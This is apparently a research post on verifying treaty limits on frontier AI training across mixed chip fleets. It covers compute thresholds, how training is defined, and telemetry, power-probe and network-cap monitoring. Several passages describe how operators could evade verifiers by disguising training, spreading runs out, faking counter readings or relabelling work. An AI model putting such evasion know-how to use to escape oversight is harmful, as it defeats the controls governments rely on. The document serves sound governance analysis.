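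The sixfold rate is an average, and a small hidden run might gain less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs but do little for small ones, or even harm them. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. But McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. An agreement that restricted such research could slow progress.

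The limit would need regular revision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised regulators to update their thresholds as the technology changed and to combine them with other measures. A regulator can update a threshold on its own authority, but under a treaty, rival governments might have to agree on each new number. Each reduction would also give their inspectors less time to catch a violation.

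An operator can also use reinforcement learning to improve an existing model, sometimes by a lot, instead of training a new one from scratch. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. Yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

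Reinforcement learning is probably the easiest kind of training to switch serving chips to, because much of the work is inference and the chips already have a model loaded. The operator could keep them running the same model, send them practice problems instead of users' requests, and use a smaller group of chips to update the parameters. It would not have to join all the chips into one machine. The MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training is 10²³ FLOP, which an Ironwood pod could perform in less than two hours at 40% utilisation, though utilisation is usually much lower when chips are generating answers.

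### How soon a verifier would have to notice

To stop a training run, rather than only prove later that it happened, a verifier has to act before the model is ready. Suppose it wants to stop the run before the halfway point and needs three days to investigate and get the chips switched off. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have about five days to notice a run on 38,000 Ironwood chips and about a month to notice one on a single pod.

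Quarterly reports would be far too slow to catch the larger diversion, since 38,000 chips could complete five such runs in 90 days. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log the chip-hours of every job. Such a log would help here only if someone checked it every few days.

The operator can make a training run harder to detect by spreading it over more time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8 takes about 630,000 chip-days on Ironwood at 40% utilisation, however the operator divides them. Using 3,100 chips for 200 days would give the verifier months to find the run but make it a much smaller part of the fleet's activity. Looking more often wouldn't be enough, because the verifier would have to recognise a few dozen cubes doing prohibited work among thousands doing permitted work.

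Stopping a run before it crosses a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is mostly unrealistic. One Ironwood pod would cross it in 16 hours, and the investigation alone would take longer. Fear of discovery might deter some operators, and the verifier could still find evidence after the run, but by then the model would exist. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. If governments want a limit that low, they would do better to make serving chips unable to join a large run, though even that would not cover the small pods and the spare cubes.

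## Where does frontier training end and other use begin?

A treaty that limits frontier training but spares consumer services has to distinguish training from inference, so that answering users' requests does not count towards the limit. It also has to distinguish frontier training from ordinary training, so that Google can keep updating the models that choose ads.

A rule could restrict any change to a model's parameters, any training run above a certain size, work on a certain type of model or for a certain purpose, or any computing that makes AI more capable. A verifier with good enough records could establish whether parameters changed and how large a run was. To apply a rule about purpose or capability, someone also has to judge what the work was for.

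### Any change to the parameters

Defining training as any computation that changes a model's parameters gives the rule a sharp edge. If an inspector computes a digital fingerprint of a model file on Monday and gets the same one on Friday, nobody has trained that copy. (The operator could have trained another copy, so the inspector would still have to account for the rest of the fleet.)

On a mixed fleet, this rule would cover far too much. Besides the ad models, it would probably include spam filters and video recommendation models, which would slowly become less accurate without retraining.

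The rule would also miss some ways of making AI more capable that leave a model's parameters unchanged. *Beyond Compute*, a 2025 paper, points to repeated sampling, in which a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem instead of one. A model's parameters also stay fixed while it writes training data for its successor, or code for the researchers building that successor.

### The size of a run

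A limit on the size of each training run does not affect the ad models. The European Union's AI Act already uses a size threshold, placing extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended using thresholds in this way, to prompt a notification or a closer look at the model's risks. A mistake then leads to some extra paperwork. In a treaty that bans runs above the threshold, the same number separates legal from illegal work, so the definition of a run matters much more.

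Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on what counts as one training run. After its initial training, an ad model keeps learning on 1 to 4 chips, in rounds that may last an hour. The MIRI draft starts to require permission at 10²² FLOP, and the model never comes near that if each round is a separate run. If all the rounds are one run, four TPU v4 chips at full speed would reach that threshold in about 105 days, but they would need 29 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft bans training outright.

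Whether fine-tuning counts together with the original training matters more for large models. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model with 100 billion parameters for Search, training it a little further on 10 billion tokens of queries and good answers. This takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the original model. The fine-tuning needs no permission if only its own compute counts, but if the original compute is added, it is illegal, and so is every later correction to the model.

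The MIRI draft avoids this by setting a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, enough for 16 such rounds of fine-tuning. But it would still need a rule for whether 20 successive rounds count as one run or 20. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 methods for enforcing AI rules through hardware, notes that what counts as a "distinct model" becomes unclear when developers keep refining the same one.

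Ansari also cites four loopholes that other researchers found in size limits. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its first training run, or let the finished model use more computing for each answer. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training, so regulators would struggle to track it.

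These loopholes used to matter less. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90–99% of all training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, so a rule that counted only the pre-training run missed at most a tenth of the total. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training in step-by-step reasoning, which can all use a lot of computing outside that run.

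### What the model is for

Drafters could instead exempt certain types of model. An inspector who could read the code would easily tell an ad model from a language model, so an exemption for ranking and recommendation models would be fairly safe. But it would cover less of the advertising business each year, because Google is putting Gemini into its ads.

An exemption by purpose is riskier because it would cover fine-tuning a general-purpose language model for an ordinary product like Search. The same work could also help frontier development. If engineers teach the model to answer long research questions for Search users, it may well get better at research for everyone else, including the people designing the next Gemini.

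A rule about purpose would also need more intrusive inspections. Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider can probably tell training from inference and measure how much computing is used, mostly from information it already has. Learning finer details, such as the type of training data, currently requires direct access to the customer's code and data. Even an inspector with that access would have to rely on the operator's account for some things, because much the same code could train a model for Search or one that rivals the world's best.

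### Training that is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training, since the model first generates answers and then learns from their scores. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so inference is a quarter of the arithmetic if the model learns from everything it generates. If it generates ten answers of equal length to each problem and learns only from the best one, inference makes up 77%.

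A strict parameter rule would count only the learning, so a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would permit a reinforcement learning run of 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in the ten-answer case. The treaty should also count the computation used to generate the answers, since the model can't learn without them. Rules about purpose or capability would cover the whole run if the developer meant it to produce a better frontier model.

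Synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model, can open a much wider gap. Suppose a teacher model that uses a trillion parameters per token writes 10 trillion tokens. This takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all of it inference. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 33 times less and below the level the MIRI draft would ban. A rule about parameters or run size would leave the teacher's inference unrestricted unless the treaty expressly added it to the student's total.

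But adding the compute used to produce the data raises a bookkeeping problem, because one dataset can train many models. If the operator may divide that compute among a hundred student models, each one's share falls to 2 × 10²³ FLOP and its total to 8 × 10²³, which is back under the legal limit. Counting the full amount toward every student would close that gap, but it would count the same computation a hundred times.

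The same accounting applies to distillation. Ansari describes a developer who trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. A treaty that covered unreleased models would catch the teacher's training unless it took place before the treaty. Every leading developer would already have a teacher model from before the treaty.

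Whether distillation should count as frontier training is debatable. A student model usually ends up somewhat weaker than its teacher, so it does not advance the frontier by itself. But the student runs on fewer chips, which frees the rest for research and reduces the compute needed to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. A rule based on purpose might well exempt a small model built to cut serving costs, but a cautious rule based on capability would probably include it.

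### Work that improves a later model

Research experiments often train small models to test an idea. A parameter rule restricts these experiments, but a size limit mostly does not, even if a company runs a very large number of them. For example, 38,000 Ironwood chips at 40% utilisation could complete about 600 runs of 10²² FLOP every day.

Such experiments produce better algorithms, which weaken any fixed limit on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year, so a fixed cap would increasingly hinder such work. Even so, Barnett's analysis suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

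Coding agents are harder still to classify. When a Google researcher asks Gemini to program a new training method, the chips do the same kind of work as when a customer asks for a web page. Rules about parameters or run size permit both requests, while a rule about purpose or capability would restrict the researcher's. The amount of computing involved is no longer trivial. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its AI research computing in one week of July.

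Instead of counting this computing, a treaty could limit which models the researchers use. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a rule that would let only models above a certain age, or below a fixed level of capability, help with AI research. They rate such rules as about as good as a cap on research computing or slightly worse, and would ideally combine the two. If the rule applied only inside the company, the verifier would still have to tell research requests from other requests. If customers had to wait for new models too, the verifier could just check whether anyone was using a model too early.

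Customer traffic can change category later. Suppose a chatbot helps a user fix a spreadsheet in March, and in June the company adds that conversation to its training data. The computing was serving under any definition in March, but by June it has also produced training data, much as the synthetic-data job did. A verifier who cares about capability would then have to correct the March figures. The distinction is even less clear if users rate the answers and the company trains on the ratings, because the customers are then doing the scoring for reinforcement learning.

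### Computing that advances capabilities

Dean and Larsen propose that companies report how they use their chips, and they base their categories on this last definition. They classify computing as "capabilities" computing if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes AI safer. Central examples are training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and a company's internal inference in support of any of these.

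A developer's coding agents and the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning can both count as frontier training, although both are inference. Customer traffic also counts if the company later trains on it or on a paraphrase of it. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a typical AI company, capabilities research uses 64% of the computing and customer traffic later used for training adds 2%, for a capabilities total of 66%.

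They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases. They still consider the definition usable because its exact wording matters little, provided that a company can't get large capability gains from internal computing that it labels as something else. On this view, it hardly matters how a small experiment on making a chatbot more polite is classified, but it would be a serious problem if a developer could label its main reinforcement learning run as politeness work.

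Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition of capabilities activities. Restricting the activity should substantially slow AI progress, it should still do so when companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job. They point out that the simplest definition, counting everything an AI company does, passes all three, but they want a narrower one so that companies can keep using computing for safety research and for customers. In doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little, but they would ignore activities that need hardly any computing.

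Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if their definition proves too hard to apply. That might work for a company that makes only AI models. But at Google, product development includes the fine-tuning for Search and arguably the ad models, which the treaty was supposed to leave alone, so companies with mixed fleets most need the exemptions that are hardest to police.

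Companies can already do some of this sorting. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing divides an $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year by use. Most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing.

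The split between safety and capabilities research is less settled. In the July week, Anthropic classified about 6% of its AI research computing as safety, but some safety work also makes models more useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that commits a fixed share of its computing to safety before knowing how well the research will work. The developer loses little by committing early unless the safety work also advances capability, so the overlap matters for the commitment policy as well as for how computing is classified.

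An unclear boundary around capabilities research matters less for a limit on its share of computing than for a ban on individual runs. Dean and Larsen consider holding capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing. If disputes over borderline jobs shift the true figure to 16%, the slowdown is nearly the same. But on a fleet of 100,000 H100s, one percent of the chip-hours in 90 days is enough for almost eight runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments could therefore use the capabilities definition to help slow AI development, but a treaty would still need a size limit to establish that nobody had carried out a forbidden run.

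### Whether training and inference are converging

Ansari doubts that the line between training and inference will remain a reliable basis for rules. Models can become more capable with more computing at inference, and developers can do more with fine-tuning. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is less clear what computing to count. Ansari adds that methods for telling training from inference depend on the two leaving different traces in the hardware, and that this difference may shrink as their designs converge.

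How much training and inference differ physically has to be measured, and Ansari doesn't estimate how fast the difference will fade. Training is still as distinct by definition as it ever was, but a growing part of the work of building a better model is inference. A ban on very large pre-training runs would still set developers back, given that Google started its most ambitious one yet this summer. A limit on post-training that counted only parameter updates would already miss much of the work.

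Proposals to permit inference and stop everything else have the same weakness. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August that companies could use all their computing for inference during a temporary pause. Permitting only inference for outside customers would be much safer, because a company could use its own inference during the pause to generate training data for its next model. Even then, some customers might be AI researchers, and a company with a mixed fleet would need an exemption to keep training its ad models.

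Dean and Larsen's definition largely avoids Ansari's objection because it does not depend on the line between training and inference. It counts a company's internal inference if that inference helps build better models. But applying it means judging what millions of internal requests were for, which would be hard for an auditor invited by the company and much harder for a foreign inspector.

A treaty for mixed fleets would probably have to combine the definitions, using a size limit that includes the computing used to produce the training data, an exemption for ranking models, and a capability test for internal inference. The table sorts eight workloads under each definition separately, with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on the training run itself. In the last column, the entries for ad models, Search and distillation are best guesses, because Dean and Larsen's central examples don't settle how to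 classify them.

| Workload | Any parameter change | Run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Type or purpose | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining ad and ranking models | Restricted | Permitted | Permitted | Probably permitted |
| Fine-tuning a model for Search | Restricted | Permitted, unless the original training counts | Restricted by type, permitted by purpose | Permitted if the gain is narrow |
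| Reinforcement learning on a frontier model | Updates restricted, writing answers permitted | Depends on size and on whether the answers count | Restricted | Restricted |
| Writing synthetic data for a frontier model | Permitted | Permitted | Restricted by purpose only | Restricted |
| Distilling a small general-purpose model | Student's training restricted, teacher's outputs permitted | Usually permitted | Restricted by type, perhaps permitted by purpose | Probably restricted |
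| Small experiments on training algorithms | Restricted if they train a model | Permitted | Restricted if meant for a frontier model | Restricted |
| Coding agents for the developer's AI researchers | Permitted | Permitted | Restricted by purpose only | Restricted if they help build better models |
| Customer traffic later used for training | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted when served | Restricted once the company trains on it |

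## Can measurements of a chip show what it is being used for?

A chip that trains a model draws power in a different pattern from one that serves it. A verifier could therefore infer the kind of job from measurements of the chips, without seeing the operator's code, data or models. This is called workload classification. It works well on small sets of Nvidia GPUs, but on a large fleet even a low error rate could produce far more false alarms than real ones.

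### Why training leaves a trace

Serving a language model involves two kinds of work. When the chip reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can go. When it writes the answer, it produces tokens one by one and spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory. Both are forward passes, while training also includes a backward pass and a parameter update.

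A chip's total energy use can't distinguish training from serving, and neither can its total number of operations. The pattern of power draw over time is more useful, because power dips during the parameter updates in training, when the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic. Memory use also differs, because a chip used for training stores gradients and other working values as well as the parameters.

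Power draw in large training runs also follows a slower cycle, because the chips draw less power while they exchange gradients than while they compute. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second. The chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle, and their power falls by about 30% during the exchange. A serving system adds and removes users' requests at every step, so its power rises and falls without a regular cycle.

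A snapshot of how hard a chip is working would not be enough to show whether it is being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked at how much arithmetic a chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 of the 286 set-ups that involved no training, the figure fell within the range for training.

### Readings from the chip's own counters

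Rahman and Tajdari's main experiment, published in June, used nine counters that Nvidia builds into its GPUs. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data the chip sends to and receives from the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second doesn't slow the chip, and the readings don't contain the model or its data.

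The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were disguised.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the recordings into 30-second intervals and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly the power pattern repeated. They fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on runs it had not learned from. It correctly classified 98.2% of intervals as training or not training. It identified 98.9% of the training intervals (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other intervals as training (its false-positive rate).

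When the researchers trained the classifier on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work. But when they trained it on a single consumer GPU, its error rate on data-centre GPUs was often above 50%. So a verifier can't assume that a classifier will work on a very different chip, such as a TPU, without training examples from similar hardware.

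Disguising training made it harder to detect. The classifier averaged 92% accuracy against kinds of disguise it had not seen, but it detected only 43% of the training in the hardest case, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. On machines with several GPUs working together, it still detected at least 99.6% of the training, which is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips.

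### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp describe an experiment with a sensor outside the chip. They clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and measured the current from the cable's magnetic field 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

Researchers tested 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model ten times doing inference and ten times doing each of three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 workloads unrelated to AI ten times each, for a total of 930 traces. A random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on language models that were not in its training data. The parameter update was the most recognisable part of training. Accuracy was still about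 95% when the researchers kept only about 38,000 readings a second, so a verifier might not need an instrument as fast as theirs.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of disguised training. A classifier trained on other disguises detected at least 99% of it in three of the four cases and 48–88% in the fourth. An extra test raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%. If that held for a large run, 10²⁶ FLOP on one Ironwood pod would take three to seven months instead of 68 days, giving the verifier more time to notice. An operator with spare chips could use them to make up the lost speed, but would then have to hide more chips.

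The 97% probably overstates how well the method would work on a serving fleet. "Inference" in this experiment included only processing prompts, not generating answers, which is a large part of a chatbot's work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) repeated the analysis on the same traces, with slower sampling and slightly fewer statistics, and got 90.8%.

Kimpson then tested two versions of the classifier on new recordings of a small language model. The version that had learned only from ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4% of prompt-reading intervals as training. The version that had also learned from disguised training was harder to fool, but it wrongly flagged all of these intervals, which made it useless for a very common kind of serving.

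### Who controls the sensor

Every recent Nvidia GPU already has built-in counters, so using them costs little, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. The operator could invent the numbers or replay an old recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this can't happen, but explain that a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed readings, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring program.

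Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this technology does not exist yet. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the obstacles in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The chips would have to withstand physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, and their reports must not leak trade secrets. New hardware also takes a long time to reach production. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) instead look for timing and memory signals that remain useful even if the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer around it.

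Usage readings from Google's TPUs would be harder to trust than readings from Nvidia's GPUs. If Nvidia built secure reporting into its GPUs, a company other than the operator would at least vouch for the readings. Google designs TPUs itself, so no second company could do that for Google's own fleet. A Chinese inspector would want to examine the reporting hardware, or have someone independent examine it, before trusting its readings.

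*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) describes a central database in which Google already records the power drawn by each TPU tray, a circuit board with four chips. The database stores five-minute averages, which would smooth away a one-second rhythm and the brief dip of a parameter update. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of facility power, a meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Google's sensors may be able to do this, but the stored records would give little indication of whether a tray was training or serving.

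An external probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, but the verifier has to enter the building, attach the probe, protect it from tampering and probably keep staff there. With one probe for every four chips, an Ironwood pod would need 2,304 probes, and the million chips in Anthropic's deal with Google would need 250,000. Each probe would also measure four chips together, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp measured one.

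A single meter on a building's power supply would be far cheaper. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data to test this method because companies keep real measurements of this kind private. In the simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of five-minute periods of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The training run usually accounted for 90% of the computing power behind the meter, but the method still worked when they reduced its share to 20%. One Ironwood pod on a site with 100,000 chips would account for only 9%, so the verifier would probably need separate meters for smaller parts of the site.

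The two kinds of sensor can also be used to check each other. Rahman and Tajdari compared readings from the GPU counters in one desktop computer with those from a smart plug at the wall. The readings agreed fairly well during ordinary work, but some disguised runs drew extra power elsewhere in the computer, which the plug recorded and the counters missed. An evader could fake the built-in readings, so Rahman has since planned a follow-up with separate hardware sensors, described in Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*.

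### How many alarms would be correct

Whether 98% accuracy is high enough to accuse someone depends on the base rate, meaning how common training is among the intervals the verifier measures.

Suppose that 1% of intervals are training and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply. Out of 100,000 intervals, 1,000 are training, and the classifier flags 989 of them. The other 99,000 are not, but it flags 3.06% of those too, which is 3,029. That makes 4,018 alarms, of which only a quarter are correct. In general, if b is the share of intervals that are training:

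share of correct alarms = (recall × b) ÷ (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, slightly more than half of the intervals were training, so 97% of the alarms were correct. A hidden run on a large fleet would be much rarer. For a fleet of 100,000 H100s over 90 days, on which nothing else is training, the same formula gives:

| Size of hidden run | Share of the fleet's time | Share of alarms that are correct |
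|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.13% | 4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3% | 30% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13% | 83% |

The number of alarms would also be unmanageable. If the verifier classified every chip every 30 seconds, this fleet would produce almost 9 million false alarms a day. Because the classifier gives a probability, the verifier could require a higher one before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

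### When more readings help

Training runs last for days, so the verifier can wait for more than one alarm before acting. If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-positive rate from 3.06% to 0.09% and still catch 97.8% of the training. With a base rate of 1%, 91% of these double alarms would be correct. Requiring three in a row would raise that to 99.7%.

But errors are often correlated. A harmless job that looks like training at noon because of the way its software works will probably still look like training at one o'clock. If all the false alarms came from jobs that always look like training, repeating the measurement would not help, and three-quarters of the alarms would still be wrong. Even if just a tenth did and the rest were random, very long observation could raise the share of correct alarms to only about 77%.

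Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that errors within the same run are strongly correlated. Their classifier was 98.15% accurate with 5-second intervals and 98.21% accurate with 30-second ones. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote over six 5-second readings would have removed nearly all of them. The classifier seems to have been wrong about certain runs for as long as they lasted. Similarly, one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier flagged every interval of prompt reading.

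Training can also go undetected however long a verifier watches. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 training runs using the most effective disguise they had found, and their test could detect 87% of them after a full day of observation. But in 25 of the runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would never have flagged them. In a small experiment on real hardware, this disguise almost doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

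Measuring many chips makes training easier to detect if the errors on each chip are independent. Among 1,000 chips that are serving users, independent errors would produce about 31 false alarms at a time and very rarely more than 50. If the chips were training together, about 989 would trigger an alarm. However, a company like Google may run the same version of Gemini on thousands of chips. If serving that version resembles training, all of those chips will trigger false alarms together, and the result will look like a real training run.

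The verifier could at least investigate those thousands of alarms as one case. If inspectors established that the software only served users, they could clear every chip that ran it, but they would have to check again when the next version came out.

Training chips also work in step, so their power swings add up at a shared meter. The combined swing of 10,000 synchronised chips is 10,000 times that of one chip, while the random fluctuations of 10,000 independent serving chips partly cancel and grow only about 100-fold (the square root of 10,000). The rhythm of a large run should therefore stand out more clearly than that of a single chip, provided the run makes up enough of the load behind the meter.

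### Looking for undeclared work instead of training

Kimpson's November paper tests a method in which the verifier records the permitted work on the operator's chips and later flags anything that looks different. This avoids teaching a classifier what training looks like. An alarm indicates undeclared work, which might be training or something harmless that the operator forgot to list.

Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of electrical current readings from one H200 chip running a small model with 168 million parameters. A detector that had learned only from idle time, prompt processing and answer generation flagged at least 99.9% of training intervals, including those in which the training was disguised. It also found all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed into serving, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

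That is a good result for a single chip, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The true rate is also uncertain, because the chip was in use for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

The method depends on a complete and honest set of recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it as undeclared. When the recordings came from a few minutes on one day, the detector flagged 29% of answer writing on other days. Inspectors also have to make sure that nobody trains a model while they record. Otherwise, the detector could accept training as normal with no sign of a problem.

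To cover Google's whole fleet, inspectors would have to record thousands of ad models, each new version of Gemini, and cloud customers' jobs that Google itself may know little about. That seems impractical. Reserving a block of chips for serving one or two models, and recording only those, would be more realistic. Google would be less free to move work around, and would have to warn the verifier before changing the software on that block.

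### Measuring how much computing took place

If a rule limits the size of training runs, the verifier also needs to know how many operations the chips performed. Every operation uses energy, so a power meter seems well suited to this. In simplified form, the calculation is:

most hidden operations = energy that declared work might not account for ÷ least energy per hidden operation

In their paper on covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 GPUs ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because number formats differ in precision. Even within one 16-bit format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data. The same amount of energy could therefore have powered very different amounts of computing.

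In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because it is relative to the chip's capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster format. The researchers reduced the figure to 5.9% with the tightest extra checks, which included repeating the declared work under known conditions. If that share also applied to 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, it would leave room for 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work in 90 days. The verifier could then rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that period, but not one of 10²⁴.

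### Gaps for a mixed fleet

No one seems to have published a test of workload classification on TPUs, which Rahman and Tajdari list as future work. The nearest research, *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), is about protecting Edge TPUs, small chips used outside data centres, from people who try to extract secrets by measuring the chips. Training on a large TPU involves the same three steps as on a GPU, so it probably leaves some trace. A verifier could now look for that trace without Google's permission if it could borrow one of the TPU systems that Google sells to customers for their own data centres.

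Neither of the two main experiments ran on a production fleet. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at a time and did not test serving many users at once. Neither study tested ad or ranking models. These models rely more on table lookups than on arithmetic, so their training may look quite unlike a language model's. It is hard to guess whether a classifier would miss it or confuse it with something else.

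If the classifier did recognise ad training, the alarm would be correct but of little use, because the experiments did not separate permitted from prohibited training. Suppose 30% of a fleet's time goes to permitted training and 1% to a hidden run. Even with a perfect detector of training, only one alarm in 31 would come from the hidden run. The verifier would have to match the other 30 with jobs the operator had declared.

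A verifier would be able to rule out some jobs by their size. Multiplying the number of chips that trigger an alarm by their top speed and the time they spend training gives an upper limit on the FLOP used. A continuously updated ad model on four chips falls so far below 10²⁴ FLOP that the verifier could ignore it. But 256 chips might be training 64 ad models or one language model, and separate readings from each chip may not show which. The verifier would also need to know which chips were working together, perhaps from their network traffic.

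Even a perfect classifier would count generating synthetic data, or practice answers for reinforcement learning, as inference. An alarm also does not prove that a model has changed. Kimpson's detector reacted just as strongly to a training run that discarded every update. Measurements can support a limit on large conventional training runs, but they would add little to a rule based on purpose or capability.

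## Can serving chips be kept from joining a large training run?

A verifier who can't tell what each chip is doing could instead limit the connections between chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips on a fast network. If serving chips sit in small groups with only slow connections between groups, they can still serve users but can't practically join such a run.

### Gradients and tokens

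A large language model is too big for one chip, so a group of chips holds each copy. The chips within a group exchange data constantly in both training and serving, but the traffic between groups differs. In training, each copy works on different examples, and at every step the copies combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. There is one gradient for each parameter, so the exchange is about as large as the model. Copies that serve users have no gradients to combine, so only prompts and answers have to enter and leave each group.

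Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much traffic training and serving each need between groups of GPUs, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes, and each copy of the model has to send and receive that much at every training step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes a second. For serving, they assume that each GPU handles 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, so a group of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs on the order of 100,000 times as much traffic between groups.

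A cap between these two figures would make ordinary training impractically slow. At 1 megabyte a second, sending R1's gradients once would take more than 15 days.

### From the Fixed Set to a switch on the cable

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, called the "Fixed Set". A manufacturer would link a small number of chips tightly together and make it hard to network them with any others. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in data centres.

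They suggest groups of 128 H100s, with a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction. They calculate that, for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, such a group needs 131 gigabytes a second in training and at most 85 kilobytes a second to serve text. They put the cap close to the serving figure because of low-communication training methods, in which copies of the model exchange less data, less often. They guess that these methods could reduce training traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. The cap would still make that training about 100 times slower.

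To enforce the cap, Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch for slow and fast settings. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without seeing the operator's code, models or data. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals, and they think all this could be ready in under two years.

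The fast setting is necessary because loading the Llama model through the slow one would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would allow fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, but a company could also use those windows to send gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server the verifier trusts could check each model before passing it on. They also point out that loading a model, unlike training, sends data in only one direction.

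### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested network limits on two machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, joined by an ordinary 100-gigabit link. Scher supervised the project, so their test isn't an independent check on the proposal.

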